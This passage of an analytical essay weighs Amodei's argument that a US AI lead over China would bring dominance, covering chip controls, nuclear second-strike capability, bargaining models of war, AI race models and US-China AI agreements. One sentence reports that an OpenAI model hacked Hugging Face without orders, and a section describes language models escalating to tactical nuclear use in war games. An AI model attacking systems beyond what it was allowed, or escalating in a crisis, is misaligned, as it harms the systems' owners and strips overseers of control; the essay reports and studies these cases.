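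Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, came out in 2026 and has a lower rated total processing performance (TPP) than the chip before it. Feith says the 950PR is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei does not plan to make a chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027.

China has made more progress in memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for about 750,000 of its two-die Ascend 910C chips, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. Futurum, a technology consultancy, says in *Escape Velocity* that the Chinese company CXMT is shipping a type of HBM in 2026 that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, and that it plans the next generation for 2027. Anthropic maintained in May that China could not make HBM at scale. If CXMT does,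 Huawei could finish many more chips, and the low estimates of its output would soon be out of date.

Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers won't help it much in the short run. It needs better machines and more memory, and the controls cover both. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on chips than against a ban on the machines that make them. Over ten years or more, even the machine controls may encourage China to develop its own machines.

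The Chinese government is also trying to get more out of the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country much as an electrical grid pools electricity. The network's target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly that of the largest American data centre that year.

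Chinese companies say they are short of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called this its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories fear the shortage will put them further behind, and that those who call the controls futile are mainly Chinese officials and state media. Both claims could be self-interested, since executives may want American chips and officials may want the controls lifted. DeepSeek's paper is better evidence than either because it was written mainly for other researchers.

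Amodei's reply to the objection is convincing if powerful AI arrives by 2028, as he expects, because Huawei's plans would not close the gap by then. His reply becomes less convincing with each year of delay after that.

### What Chinese models show

Chinese companies have built models close to the best American ones with far fewer than the millions of chips in Amodei's argument. DeepSeek did so in January 2025, and others have since. If he meant that chip controls could keep China from having anything near a frontier model, he was wrong.

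But Chinese laboratories did this partly with foreign chips. Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and SemiAnalysis says that Chinese laboratories use Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300. Their models are evidence of what skilled engineers can do while banned chips still reach them, and nobody has yet seen how they would do if the controls worked.

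If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei estimates, a company with an eleventh of the leader's computing power should be roughly 21 months behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, which on the same assumption means the leader has only about 2.2 times as much computing power. That is close to Amodei's guess in January 2025 that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. The best Chinese laboratories may have had a much smaller chip shortage than China as a whole, or they may have made up the difference through distillation and other companies' published ideas. Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. If it has, and the leaks close, the gap between the models should widen too.

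A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. If the United States could run Amodei's 50 million geniuses, China, with an eleventh of the computing power, could run about 4.5 million copies of an equally good model. That would still meet Amodei's definition of a country of geniuses, so an elevenfold advantage in chips would not by itself leave the world with only one AI superpower.

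## Would an AI lead bring military dominance?

Amodei's argument depends on a lead in AI giving a country power over other states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines one country's armed forces controlling all the geniuses while no other country has anything equivalent. He writes that the other countries would be "outsmarted at every turn" and compares the conflict to a war between humans and mice.

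The comparison fits a country with no powerful AI, but not a China whose best models are seven months behind and which has the chips to run millions of copies. To bring military dominance over China, the lead would have to be much larger than today's or produce new weapons very quickly.

### Four routes to power

Amodei describes several ways to turn AI into power. Millions or billions of AI-run armed drones, coordinated by a stronger AI, might defeat any army. AI hackers could probably break into any computer system, which would let the government using them read most of the world's electronic communications. AI propaganda could win over whole populations. AI could also advise leaders on strategy and diplomacy as a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who united Germany in the 19th century. Amodei thinks other countries could not defend themselves without comparably powerful AI.

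Propaganda is probably the hardest of these to use against a rival state. Amodei imagines an AI assistant that gets to know people over years and shapes their opinions. To influence Chinese citizens this way, the United States would need them to use American AI for years, and the Chinese government could block it. Strategic advice would be easier to use, but even excellent advice can't replace weapons that a country doesn't have. Drones and hacking are more plausible routes to dominance, but China's and Russia's nuclear weapons are an obstacle to both.

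### Second-strike capability

A nuclear-armed country can deter conquest by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities. The threat works only if the country has second-strike capability, meaning enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return.

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could take this capability away. An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch. It could also combine these methods, such as by destroying most of the missiles and intercepting the rest.

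If none of this works, even a much stronger country has limited power over a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage is enough to force Russia or North Korea to give up anything it considers vital.

Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country of geniuses. AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or help attack the satellites that detect launches. He concludes that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Even a small chance that deterrence will fail is a good reason for the United States to protect its own nuclear forces, as he recommends. But it is a weak reason to expect that an American lead would disarm China, because the United States would have to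 be almost certain that China's deterrent would fail before it planned an attack.

### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the ocean is noisy and distorts sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint clues, such as sounds, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and wakes that satellites can detect. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because any it missed could carry as many as 200 warheads.

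*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that new technology will probably protect submarines more than it threatens them. A navy can install and maintain sensors more easily in its own waters than in distant ones. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, where their ships and aircraft can threaten any American submarine searching for them. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

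Chinese and Russian submarines stay close to home partly because they are easier to detect than American ones. An American lead in AI would therefore threaten China's submarines more than a Chinese lead would threaten America's. During the Cold War, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, but even then it could not have destroyed all of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

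Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Using AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound, was the only combination that improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But an article from City St George's, University of London, argues that networks of drones and new sensors will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian study, warned that countering detection might become impossible by the 2050s.

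These forecasts all seem to assume that research will continue at roughly its usual speed. If AI sped up sensor research tenfold, as Amodei guesses it could speed up biology, 20 years of progress might take two. But the navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and China would be using its own AI to make its submarines quieter.

### Mobile missiles, missile defence and command systems

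China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding them because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could greatly shrink the area where a launcher might be, and the attacker could then bombard that area with nuclear weapons. But the defender can drape nets over roads, build decoys, drive faster and move under cloud. In a crisis, it could also shoot down some of the attacker's satellites. None of this requires advanced AI, so Amodei is wrong that defence always depends on having AI as good as the attacker's.

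Missile defence has to stop warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within 30 minutes, surrounded by decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites American plans that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

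The effect of AI on command systems is the hardest to predict. The American network has more than 150 parts, and other countries have similar backups. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack might still delay a response while the attacker hunted for launchers. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real network, because the victim might take the rehearsal for the start of a war. Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

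Destroying most of a country's nuclear weapons could still matter. If a country has 300 nuclear missiles and AI lets its enemy destroy 90 percent of them, many academics would say the remaining 30 are enough to deter an attack, since they could destroy dozens of cities. But American governments have long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile and makes their own threats more believable. AI could therefore give the United States more leverage over China without making China safe to attack.

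The case for deterrence is weakest if AI improves very fast. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say the danger depends on whether one country can turn AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but perhaps not a sudden improvement in how well the United States interpreted images it already had. Even then, a president would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody had tested in war.

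### If AI makes weapons much cheaper

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed argument against this view. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country with the missiles has the advantage, because stopping each missile costs ten times as much as building it. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the country with the interceptors.

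Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading country could then afford thousands of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its missiles would also be accurate enough for small warheads to destroy silos. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands instead of millions, which could weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one.

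Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for between half and roughly two thirds of spending, and the rest goes on making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making and launching rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. His partial answer is that many parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use for navigation can cost over $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand.

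The larger problem is timing, because the advantage lasts only while the rival's costs stay high, and those costs would fall too once the rival had similar AI. With a lead of one or two years, the United States would have to build most of this system before China could afford to respond. The first satellite in an American radar network that Pimpale mentions is not due to launch until 2028. Pimpale and Sanchez also disagree about whether satellites can find submarines at all, and Sanchez's finding deserves more weight because it comes from a detailed study of the sensors.

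### Conquest without a nuclear response

Amodei also suggests how a country might get around a nuclear deterrent that still works. It could take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to retaliate. Or it could attack with drones, betting that the victim would rather lose than start a nuclear war.

The bluff is least likely to work against a nuclear power's own territory. Winter-Levy argues that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which is stronger than on which cares more and will run greater risks. People usually care more about their country's survival than an invader does about conquering it. The bluff is more plausible when the victim is an ally. The United States might not risk nuclear war to save Taiwan from a swarm of Chinese drones, so a Chinese lead in drones could win a war over Taiwan without threatening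 America's nuclear forces.

Little evidence supports gradual conquest. Governments have used sanctions, hacking and propaganda against nuclear-armed states and have rarely got their way on important matters. AI might make these methods much more effective, but nobody has shown that it could win over a hostile country's officials or population. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

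### How quickly factories could build the weapons

Even the best weapon design has no military value until factories have built it in large numbers. The world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 300 to 500 million ambitious and a billion hard. Existing industry could therefore build Amodei's swarm of millions, but probably not a swarm of billions before the 2030s.

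New factories for more complicated robots take longer. China can build one in six to nine months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car factory takes six to ten months. A seven-month lead could easily end before the first new production line opened.

War can speed up production greatly. American fighter plane output grew by about 25 percent a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories, and a country of geniuses might find faster methods. But armed forces would still have to test the weapons, train with them and move them to where they were needed, since small drones can't fly across the Pacific.

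A country could also field new weapons faster without the best AI. In testimony, Horowitz (2026) said China could overtake the United States in fielding new undersea systems over 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect machines.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

An AI lead might eventually bring dominance through economic growth, without a war. Tom Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Today a country can't manufacture more workers, so its economy grows at a fairly steady rate. If AI and robots could do all the work, more output would pay for more robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

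Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate is proportional to output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another and at first grows at 3.3 percent a year, while the smaller one grows at half that rate. The larger economy is then three times as large as the smaller one after 15 years, six times after 24 and eleven times after 27.

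The formula assumes that countries neither trade with nor copy one another. If they trade, the largest trading bloc grows fastest, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter alone and more than half with its allies. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Since eight times a quarter would exceed the whole world's output, this calculation works only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of theirs to eight thirds.

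No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output by two-thirds. Davidson thinks a fast-growing country could accept that loss or separate from the others gradually. He worries more that other countries would copy its technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. In his example, American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots, which then belong to German factories. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls.

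One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought Davidson overestimated how easily rivals could copy the leader's technology. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, while people elsewhere would still take months to work out how a new machine was made. Davidson replied that rivals would have AI to help them copy. He accepted that AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow at this in the most extreme scenario, but doubted that factories and robots could multiply fast enough for the leader to secure its position before the others caught up.

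Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow vary widely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without new inventions. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar also expect the number of robots to double about once a year, after an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises output tenfold within a few years.

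RAND estimated that fully autonomous AI would raise annual economic growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points more than AI that only assists people. That would make an economy about 8 percent larger after two years. RAND measured the money value of output instead of its physical quantity, but this explains only part of the difference between its estimate and Binder's. RAND's model builds on established growth theory, while Binder assumes an economy that puts nearly everything it makes into further growth.

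Binder's fourfold advantage also applies only once automation is complete. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first. By the time the leader had doubled its supply, a similar rival two years behind would already have begun expanding, so the leader would have less than twice the rival's supply. A shortage of parts could also slow the start, as Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's current supply of precision gears is enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

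Davidson deliberately leaves out how other countries would respond. A nuclear-armed rival that could see itself becoming powerless would have years to threaten war. Economic growth would make nuclear deterrence more important, because the weaker side would have little else to bargain with.

### The cyber evidence from 2026

Hacking is the only one of Amodei's routes for which direct evidence of a leading model's abilities emerged in 2026. The first evidence came in April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed its skill at finding software flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its most powerful abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the two models are roughly comparable, Anthropic was about five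 months ahead of its main American rival.

AI then began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

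On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the flaws had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

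American officials had described the danger in different ways three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. These assessments could both be true if the weaknesses were serious but hard for most attackers to use.

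The discoveries support Amodei's view that first access to a model can be valuable. A government that alone knew about such a weakness might have kept quiet and used it to read other countries' secrets. Those secrets could reveal military plans or help prepare a cyberattack, but obtaining them is far from being able to disarm a nuclear power.

The separate discoveries suggest that such an advantage may not last long. If two companies can find weaknesses of this kind within the same few months, a third may soon do so too, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that there are also laboratories outside the United States. But the evidence is limited, because the companies did not say when each made its discovery or whether they had found the same weaknesses. Both also have far more chips than their Chinese rivals, so their success doesn't show that a Chinese company could do the same.

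In this case, any country can defend itself without having the best AI by adopting newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the switch to new methods was already under way.

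The speed of the switch therefore matters as much as the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water companies may take longer. In August the two companies and more than 100 others warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A country with a short lead could use that window to secure its own systems, attack other countries' systems, or both.

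### What would have to be demonstrated

Better hacking and faster research are not enough to show that an AI lead would bring dominance over a nuclear power. The leading country would also need most of the following abilities at the same time:

- **Tracking submarines:** It can follow every enemy missile submarine for months despite decoys and jamming. The US Navy could test this on its own submarines, which are harder to find than China's.
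- **Finding mobile missiles:** It can locate every launcher within minutes, including in exercises where experienced crews try to hide.
- **Stopping the missiles that survive:** Its defences can shoot down a large salvo with realistic decoys, and interceptors cost less than the missiles and decoys they have to stop.
- **Blocking the order to fire:** It can disable several independent command networks together, as well as any arrangements for retaliating without orders.
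- **Building in time:** It can deploy all the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors before its rival has similar AI or expands its nuclear forces.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of these abilities against a major nuclear power. Some would be hard to demonstrate without alarming the rival, and a government might mistake good results in simulations for proof that it would win.

A country with an AI lead would need much less to dominate a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. A few million effective drones and the ability to shut down the country's power and communications might be enough. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Amodei's comparison with humans and mice may describe their position better than China's.

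## Would a balance between two AI powers be stable?

If a lead of a year or two would not let the United States disarm China, the two countries will probably have to coexist as nuclear-armed AI powers. Amodei doubts they could do so safely. When Patel asked him in February 2026 why the two countries should not both have a "country of geniuses", he gave two reasons to fear a war between them. Attack might be so much easier than defence that the situation would be "like nuclear weapons, but more dangerous". The two sides might also be unsure whose AI would win.

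Easy attack does little to destabilise a balance while both countries have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, but without it each side wants to strike first. Amodei's description, that either side "could easily destroy everything", fits both cases.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the worst case is when attacking is easy and weapons look the same whether their owner means to attack or defend. AI that finds software flaws comes close to this case. The same model can repair a country's own computers or break into its rival's, and an outsider can't tell which use the country intends.

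### When both sides expect to win

Amodei explained his other fear by imagining two sides that each think they have a 90 percent chance of winning. At least one must be wrong, but if both believe it, they are much more likely to fight.

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that a clear imbalance of power keeps the peace better than an even balance, which is close to Amodei's case for a lead. Blainey thought wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has shown them who is stronger. In his view, a clear imbalance helps prevent war because everyone can see who would win.

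"Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, treats war as a bargaining problem. War destroys lives and property, so two countries that agree on the odds can always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the odds are even, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any split that gives each country between 40 and 60 is then at least as good for both as fighting.

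If each side expects to win 90 percent of the time, each expects 90 − 10 = 80 from fighting and demands at least that much. Their demands total at least 160, but there is only 100 to share. In general, if the two sides put their own chances of winning at *p* and *q*, a peaceful split exists only when their costs of war total at least 100 × (*p* + *q* − 1). In Amodei's example that minimum is 80, four times the 20 that the war would cost.

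| Situation | Cost of war to each side | Least that each side accepts | American share that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept even odds | 10 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Each expects to win 90% of the time | 10 | 80 | None |
| Each expects to win 90% of the time | 40 | 50 | Exactly 50 |
| Whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time | 10 | 60 | None |

In the last row, the two sides agree completely about their strength but still can't settle, because each could get 70 − 10 = 60 by attacking first. So either of Amodei's fears can prevent a settlement on its own.

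Nuclear weapons matter so much because they raise the cost of war. Suppose retaliation would cost a country 1,000, ten times the value of what is in dispute. If retaliation were certain, neither side would attack, even if it were sure to win. A 3 percent chance of retaliation adds 30 to each side's expected cost. That brings their combined cost to 80, which makes peace just possible in Amodei's example.

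But a government that trusts its AI's forecast of victory may also trust a forecast that few enemy missiles would get through. If each side put the chance of retaliation at 0.5 percent, their expected costs would total only 30, and bargaining would fail again. Amodei's example is therefore most worrying if AI makes both governments confident that they could escape retaliation, whether or not they could.

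Fearon also argued that two governments can go on disagreeing, even though they could compare information, because each has secrets and a reason to bluff. AI makes this worse. A country can parade its tanks, but if it reveals a flaw it has found in its rival's computers, the rival will fix it. Companies also keep their newest models to themselves for a time, and there has been no war between two AI powers from which to judge the odds.

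The confidence Mazarr describes among American officials and Chinese experts may be an early sign of such optimism, but it is about a long competition and is far from a belief that either country would win a war. Good AI advice might also bring the two governments' estimates closer together, at least where those estimates depend on public facts.

### When one side expects to fall behind

Two countries that agree about their present strength may still fight over how it will change. Robert Powell, another American political scientist, explained why in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). A country that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

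Suppose China and the United States are disputing something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would settle who gets it for all the remaining years, but each side would lose 100 in the fighting. China has a 50 percent chance of winning now but expects only a 10 percent chance from next year on, because American AI is improving faster. If it fights now, it can expect half of 1,000, minus 100, which is 400. If it waits, the United States might give it the whole 100 this year. But a war next year would give China an expected 10 percent of 900, minus 100, which is a loss of 10, so the United States could safely keep everything from then on. China can therefore expect 400 by fighting now and at most 100 by waiting.

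A steady split would be better for both than a war. If China received 45 a year, it would end up with 450 and the United States with 550, while each can expect only 400 from a war. But nothing would stop the United States from breaking the deal the next year, and China attacks because it knows this.

Whether China would fight now depends on how fast its chances are falling. If they fell only to 45 percent, a war next year would still be worth 305 to China, and the United States would have to offer at least that much to avoid one. With the 100 from this year, China could get 405 by waiting, slightly more than by fighting now.

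Katzke and Futerman see this danger in a race to superintelligence, and Amodei's plan faces it too, with China as the country falling behind. Even if Amodei sincerely wanted only a strong negotiating position, a later American government could want more. The Chinese government might therefore fear how the United States would use a large lead.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor shows how export controls can contribute to such a decision. In the summer of 1941, the United States and its partners cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to last two years at most, and they attacked that December instead of waiting to grow weaker. The comparison has limits, since China can make some chips itself and the United States now has nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has started a major war to stop another from overtaking it. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear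 sites in 1969 but did not.

Parity and a bid for dominance are therefore dangerous for different reasons. At parity, both countries can more easily believe that they would win, whereas during a bid for dominance they may agree about who is winning, which frightens the loser. Amodei's argument shows that a balance could fail, but not that trying to escape one would be safer. A small, steady lead might avoid the worst of both, unless AI were improving so fast that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

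### When closeness makes both sides careless

Two AI powers that never went to war might still hurry each other into building something they couldn't control. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. With two teams, it works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum.
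2. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Care slows it down.
3. The team with the higher score, its capability minus its care, builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster for both with a probability of 1 minus the winner's care.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At full enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster.

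Suppose each team knows both teams' capabilities. The leader will be as careful as it can without tempting the other team to overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Its level of care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 results in a care level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to 50 percent. If the enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with the smaller lead and zero with the larger one.

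The model supports Amodei's claim that a wide lead allows more caution, and it suggests that a leader might use the time for safety even without a law requiring it. It also suggests that governments could reduce the danger by making defeat less frightening, but a plan that promises the loser an "eternal 1991" works against that.

More surprisingly, information can raise the risk of disaster in the model. With two teams at full enmity and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, there is no disaster if neither knows any capability, even its own, because both take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both. Teams that don't know where they stand plan for an average race, while a team that knows it is behind or only just ahead cuts its precautions. Full information is not always worse than partial information. With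 half the enmity and half the range of capability, the three figures are 0, 56 and 42 percent.

Newer models differ mainly in how much weight a shared disaster has in each side's decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 paper, reaches the bleakest conclusion. In its formula, each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, both sides therefore do as little of it as they can. But the formula leaves out the harm from an AI that nobody controls, so it largely assumes the result.

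*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes that harm and still finds a "suicide region", in which competitors deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Even a competitor that accounts for all the damage to itself deploys too early, because it ignores the equal damage to its rival.

Other models leave more room for restraint. Roussel and colleagues let each of two states race or pause, and calculate how high the costs must be before each combination of choices is in both states' interest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The most dangerous situation may therefore be one where the risk is high but both sides believe it is low.

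Restraint is harder to maintain when competitors can hide their progress, as Fudenberg and Koh also find. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by letting firms see a rival's internal abilities only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. A country that suspected its rival of breaking an agreement would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the rival had broken it.

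The number of competitors also matters. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed. Two AI powers with several competing companies each could therefore be less careful than two powers with a single project each. All these models are better for working out the direction of a change's effect than for predicting how likely a disaster is, because nobody has observed such a race to its end.

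### What crisis games have found

War games have people make the decisions that the models reduce to formulas. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and technology companies through an imagined future of AI development. "Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what the organisers saw over 43 games. Races were destabilising, and good outcomes depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

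The organisers drew these findings from experience and did not compare races with balances under controlled conditions. They also wrote the rules, which make dangerous AI possible. The games can show how an agreement might break down, but not how often real agreements would.

In a more controlled experiment, "Human vs. Machine" (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. When the models acted out discussions between team members, the members agreed far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

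In "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models lead both sides of a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the 21 games. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the crisis as fiction, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Both experiments still give good reason not to let a model make such decisions, but they are poor evidence about whether two governments with powerful AI would go to war, because no people led either side in Payne's games and the experts in Lamparth's faced a single invented crisis.

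### Hotlines and human control

The United States and China have begun to set up some safeguards. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes a more pragmatic approach to AI at the May summit in Beijing, where the two presidents promoted a relationship of "strategic stability". At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

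A hotline could help if an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders, as OpenAI's model did when it hacked Hugging Face in July. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered the attack. An American official could call to say it was an accident, although a real attacker would give the same excuse. China also might not answer. Its defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

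On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But in September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

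The most specific promises concern human control of weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand. Neither side gives up much by keeping this promise, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

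Trump and Xi went further, by Bessent's account, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow AI to fire a missile on its own during an operation that a person had already approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

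Outsiders would find it hard to check either version. An officer who has two minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have no real chance to question it. The agreement would do more for stability if it gave officers enough time and independent information to reject a recommendation.

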